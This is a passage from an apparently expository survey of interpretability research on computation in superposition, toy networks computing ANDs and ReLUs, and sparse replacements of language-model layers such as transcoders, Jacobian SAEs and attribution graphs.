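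It also matters that computing the ANDs of all pairs is a single regular task. A short rule can generate the random subsets, and the same layer works whichever ANDs are read out later. By contrast, choosing particular ANDs and putting them in particular places takes up parameters.

### The width of the stored vector

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead ask how many dimensions the stored vector h needs if the number of neurons is unlimited. They store n on/off features along random directions wᵢ, turn on k at random, and give each pair of features its own threshold unit. The unit for features i and j computes (wᵢ + wⱼ) · h. Without interference, this is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are on, so a threshold of 3/2 gives their AND.

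The interference has a standard deviation of about √(2k/d). Most errors come from the roughly kn pairs with exactly one active feature. The correct reading for these pairs is 1, and an error occurs if interference raises it to 3/2 or more. Each pair fails with probability roughly e^(−d/(16k)), so the expected number of errors goes to zero when d is above 16k log(kn), which is about 16k log n if n is far larger than k.

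However, half that width, 8k log n, is enough for the probability of at least one error to go to zero. The two widths differ because errors come in groups. If an active feature has an unusually high reading, it can cause errors in its pairs with many inactive features at once. Inputs where this happens are rare, but they produce so many errors that they account for most of the average. In one extreme setting, with k = 1,024 and n = k⁶⁴, none of 4,096 simulated inputs produced an error, although the expected number of errors per input was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

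Raising the threshold towards 2 reduces the two widths to 4k log n and 2k log n. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so their largest errors are bigger and need a wider margin. If the units must be right for every possible set of active features, the width must grow as k² log n.

For n = 65,536 and k = 50, a finite-size version of the formula gives a width of about 5,300 for all the ANDs to become reliable. Recognising every feature separately requires a width of only about 1,900. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, threshold units could therefore identify the active features but could not reliably compute all their ANDs in one step. A network could first identify the features and then combine them, but this would require an intermediate neuron for each feature.

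Li and colleagues' widths don't measure the number of neurons, since computing all pairs would use 2.1 billion threshold units in this example. Storing the results would also take a lot of space, because 50 active input features turn on 1,225 ANDs at once.

| Result | Task | What it limits | Width at fixed k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | all pairs | neurons; readouts are free | a power of log n is enough |
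| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | all pairs | neurons; readouts are free | about √n is enough |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits | n gates per layer | width of every layer | about n^(2/3) is enough (proof sketched) |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | any ordered list of q ANDs | parameters, in square matrices | at least of order √(q log q) |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | any q ANDs | width of every layer | order √q log q is enough |
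| Li and colleagues | all pairs | stored vector; each pair has its own unit | order log n |

### Narrow dense layers and wide sparse networks

Adler and Shavit's construction is an example of the imitation view. A few narrow, dense matrices imitate a much wider network in which each neuron takes two features as input. The wider network doesn't necessarily have more connections. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and its limit is 6.3 million ANDs. A network with one neuron for each of those ANDs has 12.7 million incoming connections.

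The parameter count therefore limits the larger network that a trained layer could be imitating. If an analysis of such a layer listed 100 million unrelated ANDs, the weights could not have specified them all independently. Either the list would follow a regular pattern, or many of the ANDs would just happen to be readable, as in a random layer. The bound does not limit how many functions a particular network computes, because a network might compute a very large but regular set that takes few bits to describe. Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument to the training of language models, but leave the main step unproved.

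The constructions also differ in how many neurons a single function depends on. In the sparse construction, the AND of two features depends on an identifiable set of neurons, although each of them is also used for many other pairs. In Newgas's circuit, it depends on all 1,000 neurons, and removing any one of them slightly changes every output. A search for a small set of neurons that computes this AND would fail, even though the function has only two inputs and a simple description in terms of features. The same neurons also make the OR and XOR of those features readable, so we can't tell from the layer's activations alone which of these functions the rest of the network uses.

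## Whether training produces computation in superposition

The constructions for computing ANDs use weights designed by people, so they don't show that gradient descent would find such solutions. Earlier trained examples had extra help, since the network of Elhage and colleagues applied a second ReLU to each of its 100 outputs, and Newgas's had a free readout for every pair of inputs. A stricter test gives a network fewer neurons than functions to compute and only a linear readout. Three papers, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, have analysed one small network of this kind, and each changed the conclusion about whether it computes in superposition.

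### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the network to test a method for decomposing weights. Its input is a list f of 100 feature strengths, most zero and the others random between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix writes each feature along its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its output back to it, and the transpose of the same matrix then maps the stream to 100 outputs. Training minimises the squared error between these outputs and the targets fᵢ + ReLU(fᵢ).

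The residual stream already carries fᵢ, so the neurons seem to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute. The naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, it is positive half the time and its average square is 1/3, so its expected squared error is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network reached about 0.06 and spread each feature over several neurons instead of favouring half of the features. Braun and colleagues thought it was computing more functions than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but their experiments did not establish whether it did. They chose a stream of 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive solution at that width,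 while narrower streams caused more interference.

### The mixing term

The rebuttal starts from the residual stream. Let E be the fixed matrix, with one column of length one for each feature, and let A and B be the input and output weights of the neurons. The network's output is

Eᵀ(Ef + B ReLU(AEf)) = EᵀEf + EᵀB ReLU(AEf).

If the columns of E were perpendicular, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I, and the first term would be exactly f. Random directions overlap slightly, however. With M = I − EᵀE, the first term is f − Mf. The target is f + ReLU(f), so the neurons have to supply the difference:

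y = ReLU(f) + Mf.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the original network is therefore equivalent to a single layer of 50 neurons trained on this y. The mixing term Mf adds a little of every other feature to each target. The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size.

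Bhagat and colleagues trained the simpler network with different choices of M. The original M reproduced the earlier results, and a random symmetric M matched them almost exactly. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they increased the size of a random M, the loss fell until the entries were about 0.03 and then rose again. To test whether mixing only helped the network find a good solution that would then work without it, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on clean targets. The loss immediately returned to the naive level.

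A short calculation for inputs with one active feature suggests why the extra term makes the task easier. If feature j has a positive strength, the output is that strength times column j of some matrix C. The output is computed from 50 neurons, so C has rank at most 50. On clean targets, C should equal the identity matrix I, which has rank 100, so the squared entries of I − C add up to at least 50. The naive solution reaches exactly 50, so when features are so rare that they never occur together, no network of this kind can beat it on clean targets under squared error.

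With mixing, C should instead equal I + M, which stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors from about 0.3 to 1.5. The neurons can cover the 50 most stretched directions, and the other 50 contribute only about 29 to the squared error. If the neurons stay inactive for negative strengths, the mixing term adds about 10 to the error for those strengths. The total is 39 instead of 50, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.065, close to the trained network's.

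The trained weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within the space spanned by the 50 directions that I + M stretches most, and that their input weights were mostly nonnegative. Weights they derived from M alone, without training, also beat the 0.083 line, though by less than the trained network.

That line is the naive loss on clean targets, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out how well a naive solution adapted to the mixed targets would do. The stronger evidence is that the advantage disappears when M = 0. They say they have not fully reverse-engineered the network, which is why their title includes "probably".

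### Why the exponent matters

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(f). Each of the 100 features was active with probability 0.02, so two were active at a time on average. Under squared error, the 50 neurons again learned only 50 of the features. When training minimised the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 about equally well.

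To see how the exponent changes the preferred solution, take one active feature of strength 1. The naive solution makes an error of 0 for half of the features and 1 for the other half, which averages 1/2 for any exponent. Now suppose that the features share neurons evenly. The active feature's own output is s, and about 0.1s leaks into each of the other 99 outputs. The factor of 0.1 is the Welch bound for 100 directions in 50 dimensions. With exponent q, the error is about

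(1 − s)^q + 99(0.1s)^q.

| Exponent q | Naive solution | Best s when sharing | Error when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.006 |

Under squared error, the 99 small leaks in the superposition solution add as much loss as superposition removes, so it and the naive solution have equal loss. The naive solution then does better on inputs with several active features, because its neurons never mix two features. If the loss uses a higher power of the error, small leaks add almost nothing to it, while a large error on one feature adds a lot.

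The experiments gave the same result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with error exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all of them reached the shared solution. They measured how unevenly the error fell on the features by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. A network that computes half of the features perfectly and the rest not at all scores 1. Training with squared error gave 0.999, and the higher exponents gave between 0.028 and 0.046. These values varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds. With the fourth power, the average slope of the outputs was 0.81, close to the 0.82 in the table.

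The fourth-power loss of the naive solution was about 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs reduced this only to 26 times, and the loss of a random network was 56 times that of the trained network. There is no mixing term here that could explain the trained network's advantage.

### The code the network learned

Each feature in the fourth-power network has large positive weights (about 0.34) to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights (about −0.02) to the rest. Each neuron receives large weights from 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons with large weights acts as a codeword for the feature, and the output weights approximately invert the input weights.

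Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codewords by taking the neuron values that one feature produced and placing them on the codeword neurons of another feature. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. The set of active neurons therefore determines which output the network produces, regardless of the neurons' exact values.

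Few details of the code seem to matter. A network built from the learned codewords and only three fitted numbers (the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the output) had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks from codes of their own design, with five neurons per feature. The best network, with 1.12 times the loss, used a code that spread the features evenly across neurons and kept the overlaps between codewords small. A random code with reduced overlaps gave 1.36 times the loss. Without reduced overlaps, the even code gave 1.67 times the loss and the random code 1.90 times. The trained network's advantage from its exact weights is still partly unexplained.

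These codewords resemble the random sets of neurons in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, although that construction computes ANDs of on/off features. Newgas's network also computed ANDs, but it used every neuron for every output. It is unclear which aspects of the tasks and training cause the two trained networks to share neurons so differently.

### Networks trained on ANDs

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for similar codes in networks trained on logical formulas. Their main example was a network with 16 on/off inputs, 16 neurons and one output, trained to detect whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND.

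Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights. For example, inputs 3 and 11 formed an AND and had positive weights to the same six neurons. These neurons had a negative offset, so they responded strongly only when both inputs were on. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different ANDs and shared only two of the neurons. A neuron with a negative output weight cancelled most of the resulting false signal. If the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, Adler and colleagues could usually reconstruct all of it from the input weights by matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size.

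One neuron in this network responded to four of the ANDs, even though there were enough neurons to give each AND two of its own. Adler and colleagues suspect that solutions with shared neurons far outnumber those without, and that gradient descent is therefore more likely to find a solution with shared neurons. Shared neurons alone are therefore not evidence that a network computes more functions than it has neurons.

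In larger experiments, the formulas had up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. For each AND, the researchers counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights on all four inputs. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, the count was about 14 per AND, compared with roughly 2 if the signs were random. The count fell as they added ANDs, and errors began once it dropped below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. This happened when there were about as many ANDs as neurons, in networks of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. They conclude that these networks did not really achieve superposition.

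A counting argument explains the limit. About half of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of the input weights to those neurons are positive. With d neurons and n inputs, that leaves dn/4 positive weights. Each four-input pattern uses four of them, so q ANDs can have on average about

dn/(16q)

patterns each. This equals 2 when q = dn/32. The experiments all had 32 inputs, for which the limit is exactly q = d. The match between the number of ANDs and the number of neurons may thus be an accident of the input size, and the formula would allow more ANDs than neurons if there were more inputs. Adler and colleagues also report that networks handled many more ANDs when each had only two inputs.

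The task is easier than computing every AND for later use, because the network only has to report whether any of them is true.

### Readable functions and used functions

Researchers don't know in advance which functions a layer of a large language model computes, so they often train a linear probe to look for one. A successful probe for an AND is weak evidence that the model learned to compute it, because a linear probe can also read ANDs from a wide layer with random weights. In some of Newgas's runs with ten or more active inputs, training left the neurons' input weights at their random starting values and adjusted only the readout.

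Marks found that XORs of arbitrary concepts can be read from the activations of language models. Hänni and colleagues suggest that functions which are readable but unused could explain this. They add that a direction can explain a high percentage of the variance, such as 80%, without the model using the concept, and they are cautious about SAE latents for the same reason.

Running the probe on a copy of the layer with random weights would show how much of the probe's success depends on training. Finding out whether later layers use the AND requires a different test, an intervention. A researcher could shift the activation vector as if the AND were true, keep the readings of the two separate features fixed, and check whether the output changes as it normally does when both features are on. The network in the codeword experiment passed a test of this kind, but its only later layer was its own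 linear readout.

### From small networks to language models

The fourth-power network receives each feature as a separate input, whereas a layer of a language model receives features that already overlap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim began to test this harder case by first compressing the 100 features into 50 dimensions. The unevenness score rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the naive value of 1. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the score was 0.06. They checked how the error was distributed but not whether the same code had formed. They also leave open whether sharing survives in networks with several layers, and whether error-correcting layers like those of Hänni and colleagues would appear.

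The effect of the exponent is also hard to extend to language models, which learn to assign a high probability to the next token. No term in this loss directly measures the error of an intermediate feature, so how much an error raises the loss depends on what later layers do with it. If later layers remove small errors and pass on large ones, training might favour shared neurons, as the fourth power does. If errors add up linearly on the way to the output, training could act more like squared error, which favoured one neuron per feature in the small network.

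## Replacing layers with sparse functions of features

A more direct way to look for sparse computation in a language model is to replace one of its layers with a sparse function of features and test whether the model still behaves the same way. An SAE only describes the activations before or after a layer, while a replacement has to compute the layer's output from its input. Researchers can then check whether the replacement's connections are sparse, as the imitation view predicts.

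### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. If h is the input to the MLP, the transcoder computes

cᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ · h + bᵢ)

T(h) = c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ + b₀,

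and training minimises

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖² + α(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

Latent i reads along the direction rᵢ and writes along the direction mᵢ. An SAE has the same form, but it reconstructs its own input.

The different target makes connections between layers much easier to describe. With one SAE before the MLP and another after it, the MLP's neurons lie between the two sets of latents. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(f₁ − f₂). Its derivative with respect to f₁ is 1 when f₁ is larger than f₂ and 0 otherwise, so the connection from the first feature depends on the input. A latent after the MLP typically depends on many such neurons. A transcoder replaces the neurons, so the only nonlinearities left in the MLP's place are those of the latents.

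The weight between two latents follows from the way the residual stream adds things up. The stream that a later layer reads, h′, is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. If a transcoder stands in for an earlier MLP, part of that sum is c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ. A latent j in a later transcoder, with reading direction r′ⱼ, therefore receives

r′ⱼ · h′ = c₁(m₁ · r′ⱼ) + … + cₙ(mₙ · r′ⱼ) + contributions from everything else.

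Latent i contributes its strength on this input, cᵢ, multiplied by the weight mᵢ · r′ⱼ, which is the same on every input. For example, if the weight is 0.5, an earlier latent of strength 3 adds 1.5 to the later one.

The same calculation with token embeddings in place of mᵢ gives the tokens that directly activate a latent. For one latent in GPT-2's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what later latents respond to without looking at text that activated them. One latent in the ninth layer received strong contributions from latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations in brackets, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

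This advantage did not seem to come with lower quality. With the same number of active latents, transcoders preserved the language model's loss at least as well as SAEs on the MLP's output. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 latents from an SAE on the MLP's input. However, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so the comparison of losses may favour transcoders.

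### Attention and normalisation

The weight mᵢ · r′ⱼ covers only the direct path between two latents on the same token. Attention heads also copy information from one token to another. If a head applies the matrix O to what it copies and gives the earlier token an attention score of a, then latent i on the earlier token adds

a cᵢ (r′ⱼ · Omᵢ)

to latent j on the later one. The last factor is fixed, but a depends on the activations at both tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention scores as given, so their circuits show what a head copies but not why it attends to that token.

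Normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer, so a latent's input also depends on directions to which the latent gives no weight. Suppose a simplified normalisation scales every vector to length one, and the stream has a component of 3 along one direction and 4 along a perpendicular one. The stream's length is 5, so a latent with a weight of one on the first direction and zero on the second receives 3/5, or 0.6. If the second component grows to 6, the length becomes about 6.7 and the latent receives only 0.45. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the scale at its value on a given prompt. The connections are then linear for that prompt, but the circuit omits the effects that features have on latents by changing the scale.

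### Fixed weights are not sparse weights

Training penalises a transcoder for active latents but not for connections between them, and almost any two directions overlap somewhat. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them. For example, in an 18-layer language model, many of the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games.

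One way to filter out such connections is to multiply each weight by the average strength of the earlier latent, counting most heavily the tokens on which the later latent is strongly active:

(mᵢ · r′ⱼ) × average of cᵢc′ⱼ / average of c′ⱼ.

With this correction, a weight of 0.5 between latents that are never active together becomes zero. A weight of 0.02 becomes 0.2 if the earlier latent has a strength of 10 whenever the later one is active. After the correction, many more of the game latent's top connections made sense.

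But the correction can also move extremely small weights to the top of the list, so the ranking depends heavily on which latents occur together and not just on the model's weights. It also misses inhibition. If latent i always keeps latent j inactive, the product cᵢc′ⱼ is always zero, and the connection drops off the list however strong it is. This is a serious omission for measuring how sparse the connections are, because in the dense layer described earlier, explaining why most outputs stayed inactive took nearly all of them.

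### Penalising the connections

Farnik and colleagues instead train dictionaries to have sparse connections. Their Jacobian SAEs are a pair of TopK SAEs, one for the input of an MLP layer and one for its output. Training penalizes the same derivatives they used to test for sparse connections. These derivatives form the Jacobian, a matrix with entries ∂gᵢ/∂cⱼ, where cⱼ is the strength of input latent j and gᵢ is the strength of output latent i. With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for each token, but at most k² can be nonzero because each SAE has at most k active latents.

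For an MLP with one row of neurons, we can write each entry as a sum over the neurons t:

∂gᵢ/∂cⱼ = Σₜ (rᵢ · oₜ) sₜ (aₜ · mⱼ).

Here mⱼ is the direction of the input latent, aₜ holds the neuron's input weights, sₜ is the slope of its nonlinear function at the current input, oₜ holds its output weights, and rᵢ is the reading direction of the output latent. The calculation is fast enough to repeat throughout training. On Pythia-70M, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

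The training objective adds the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs and the penalty

(λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |∂gᵢ/∂cⱼ|.

The penalty makes most derivatives small but not exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues measured the share above thresholds such as 0.01. In Pythia-410M, with k = 32, a moderate penalty greatly reduced this share with little harm to the SAEs. At λ = 0.5, replacing activations with their reconstructions increased the model's loss only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs, and descriptions of the latents were about as accurate as for ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties eventually worsened reconstruction, almost entirely in the SAE for the MLP's output.

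The comparison with a randomised network is more informative here than it was for ordinary SAEs. The penalty removed many more of the large derivatives in the trained model than in the randomised one. If the SAEs could have made the connections in any layer sparse just by choosing convenient directions, the penalty should have had about the same effect on both networks. The result suggests that training creates some of the sparsity in the connections, although ordinary SAEs mostly fail to find it.

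Farnik and colleagues also tested whether a small derivative means that a large change has little effect. They subtracted 1 from the strength of an active input latent (the median strength was 2.5) and compared the resulting change in an output latent with the change the derivative predicted. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. This addresses much of the objection that derivatives are only local, but the test changed one latent at a time. For example, the function g = c₁c₂ is linear in each input, but each input determines how much the other matters.

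The derivatives also describe only one token at a time. Because the slopes sₜ change with the input, an output latent could depend on five inputs at each token but on thousands over a whole book. Sparse derivatives are therefore not enough to give a network sparse wiring in the sense of the imitation view.

### Circuits for a task

A circuit can explain a model's behaviour on a whole task, meaning a set of prompts with a common measure of success. Dunefsky and colleagues studied 100 prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a later year. They replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder and kept only the latents whose strengths varied most across the prompts. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and sets of fewer than 24 latents worked better than the same number of the original neurons. The most important latents responded to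 years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow.

Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, because that latent promoted all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original layer. The experiment is good evidence that one layer's contribution to one task has a sparse description, but it left the rest of GPT-2 unchanged.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from the SAE latents that causally affect a chosen behaviour. One can estimate a latent's effect without removing every latent in turn, by multiplying its strength by the derivative of the measure of success with respect to that latent. Marks and colleagues used their circuits to make a classifier generalise better, by having a person pick out latents irrelevant to the intended task and then removing them. They also generated thousands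 of circuits for behaviours discovered automatically.

A person can judge which parts of a circuit of latents are irrelevant, which is a practical advantage over circuits made of attention heads or polysemantic neurons. But editing a classifier this way requires only that the selected latents matter for it, so a circuit can be useful for editing while leaving out much of the computation.

### Graphs for a single prompt

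Ameisen and colleagues explain one output on one prompt at a time. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. A single latent can represent a feature that several layers amplify, whereas separate transcoders would need a latent in each layer. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

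For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and error nodes, which stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder misses. The graph is built as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention scores and normalisation scales at the values they take.
2. For each pair of nodes, add up the weights of all linear paths from one to the other, including paths through attention heads, and multiply by the strength of the earlier node.
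3. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output, either directly or through other nodes.

Because step 1 makes all the paths linear, the contributions into a latent add up exactly to its value before its threshold.

About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Step 3 typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 connections, for example, would have an average of 67 incoming connections per node and almost half of all possible connections. The graph is small compared with the model, but its connections aren't especially sparse. Researchers make it readable by grouping similar latents by hand.

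In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph computes the last digit, and others estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of selected latents in the model. Reversing those for a last digit of 6 changed only the ones digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Across their examples, such interventions mostly agreed with the graphs, though these tests also kept the attention scores fixed. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, groups at several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

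A graph for one prompt may not hold for the next. If it shows a latent for Polish surnames activating a later latent, we cannot infer from it whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out. Averaging many graphs can also mislead. If one latent activates a later latent on half of the prompts and a different latent activates it on the other half, the average shows two moderate causes, although no single prompt has both.

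To make a claim about addition in general, Ameisen and colleagues therefore also examined how latents respond to all sums of two-digit numbers. They found latents for particular combinations, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. A short argument explains why a model needs such intermediate steps. Before its threshold, a latent that reads the two numbers linearly has the value A(x) + B(y). For any such latent,

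[A(1) + B(4)] + [A(2) + B(3)] = [A(1) + B(3)] + [A(2) + B(4)].

If a latent is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single latent can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers.

### What error terms hide

A transcoder never reproduces an MLP perfectly, so an attribution graph includes the difference. On the chosen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure the error e = MLP(h) − T(h) and add it back as a constant:

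MLP(h) = T(h) + e.

The corrected network then gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this is true for any transcoder T. If T always output zero, e would contain the MLP's entire output and the latents would explain nothing. The graph has no connections into its error nodes, so it doesn't show what caused the errors.

The corrected transcoder also stops matching the MLP when the input changes, because the error term stays fixed. Suppose an MLP computes ReLU(x) and its transcoder outputs half of that. At x = 2, the transcoder outputs 1, and adding the error of 1 gives the correct output of 2. If we then set x to 0, the MLP outputs 0, but the corrected transcoder still outputs the error of 1.

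Even a transcoder with no error can have the wrong mechanism. Suppose one layer of a model computes a = ReLU(x − 1) and the next reads a and writes 2a. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce both outputs with a single latent in the first layer that contributes a to the first layer's output and 2a to the second's. If we changed a in the residual stream between the layers, the model's second output would change and the transcoder's would not. Interventions are therefore necessary even when the outputs match. Shi and colleagues treat substitution and causal explanation as separate levels of evidence for the same reason.

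*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the influence in such graphs passes through error nodes, using two scores from Ameisen and colleagues. For both scores, the absolute values of each node's incoming contributions are scaled to add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming contributions that does not come directly from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

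Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents for each layer. They compared four ways of deciding which latents are active. For each token, their own method ranks the latents from all layers together and keeps the 360 with the largest outputs. The scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| Rule for active latents | Active latents per token, all layers | Unexplained variance | Completeness | Replacement |
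|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| 10 in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Sharing helps because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. With 10 active latents in every layer, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The shared rule assigned 12 to 14 latents to most of the middle layers and an average of fewer than one to the last. Reconstruction improved in 27 of the 36 layers and got worse in the last nine.

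In the best case, about 38% of the influence on the output still comes from error nodes, even though errors make up only about 10% of a typical node's input. The share is larger at the output because influence passes through several nodes, and errors enter at each one. If each node receives 10% of its input from errors, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the influence along a five-step path comes from sources other than errors.

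These scores do not exactly measure shares of the computation. If a latent receives +10 and −9 from other latents and +1 from an error node, the error counts as 5% of its input, but removing it would halve the latent's value from 2 to 1. Having more active latents can also raise the replacement score without improving the reconstruction. The transcoder with learned thresholds had the second-highest replacement score despite having the worst unexplained variance, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents.

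Unexplained variance falls slowly as the dictionary grows or as more latents are active. In one set of experiments, doubling the number of latents lowered it by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it by about 9%. If these trends continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many latents or 200 times as many active ones.

### Running without error terms

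A stricter test leaves out the errors and runs the sparse replacement by itself. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and kept the attention layers. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text, since they included only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement therefore got half of them wrong.

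Errors accumulate in such a run, and the damage depends on how strongly later layers amplify them.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured this amplification by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-8B, errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew severely by the time they reached the output, while errors at layers 24 to 30 hardly grew. The reconstructions at the later layers were also more accurate. Replacing layer 4's activations raised the average loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits per token, while replacing layer 30's raised it only to 6.2. The differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2.

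They turn such measurements into a certificate, a bound on the original model's loss that has to pass through the SAE:

original loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + 17η + sampling margin.

Here η is the share of new texts that need latents absent from an earlier sample of text, and 17 bits is roughly the largest possible difference in loss. The certificate counts as informative if the bound is below 17 bits, which is the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. At layer 4, the first two terms alone total about 26 bits, so no amount of data could make the certificate informative. Nor could any amount of data make it informative at layers 8, 12 and 16. In the more conservative of two versions, an informative certificate required 450,000 text samples at layer 20 and 10,000 at layer 30.

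Passing this test means fairly little, since layer 20 passes even though the SAE raises the loss to 8.7 bits. Measuring the original model's loss directly also gives a much tighter bound on it, so the certificate is useful only as a check on the SAE. It concerns average predictions, not whether the replacement uses the same mechanism. The failures at early layers may also not be typical. Cunningham and colleagues' replacement in layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the loss by only 0.47 nats, or about 0.7 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest latents in every SAE, regardless of the rule it was trained with, which might have contributed to the large losses.

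### Transcoders with few connections

None of these replacements has a small set of connections that stays the same on all inputs. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post on early-stage work, describes an attempt to build such a replacement for the six layers of Pythia-70M. For each pair of latents in different layers, training either keeps the connection or sets it to zero on all inputs. The replacement then computes each latent from the few earlier latents connected to it, without error terms. It still takes its attention scores and normalisation scales from the original model, and every latent can also depend directly on the initial token embeddings.

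During training, the dictionaries are run both on the original activations and in this sparsely connected form, with a penalty for differences between the two runs. Without this penalty, the replacement might learn to reproduce the activations by a different mechanism. The post also discusses adding the error terms back to improve the fit, but training might then enlarge the errors so that later latents could use information in them.

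Reconstruction improved as the number of connections increased, but only up to a point. Even with every connection allowed, it was still worse than with ordinary dictionaries, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many latents also died during training. This happened with ordinary dictionaries in the same set-up too, so the sparse connections were probably not the only cause.

Many of the connections made sense, but often there were too many to understand. One latent in the third layer responded to capitalised words after "of" and had 169 of about 16,000 possible connections. Most of these came from latents for "of" in different contexts. The relevant input was probably a single direction for "of", which the dictionary had split into many latents. Bushnaq's example of the animals and their attributes suggests that better training may not fully solve this, because a model can use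 both the general direction and the specific ones. The post draws no conclusion about whether sparse connections can work, and its results are weak evidence either way because so many latents were dead.

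## Sparse weights and sparse decompositions of weights

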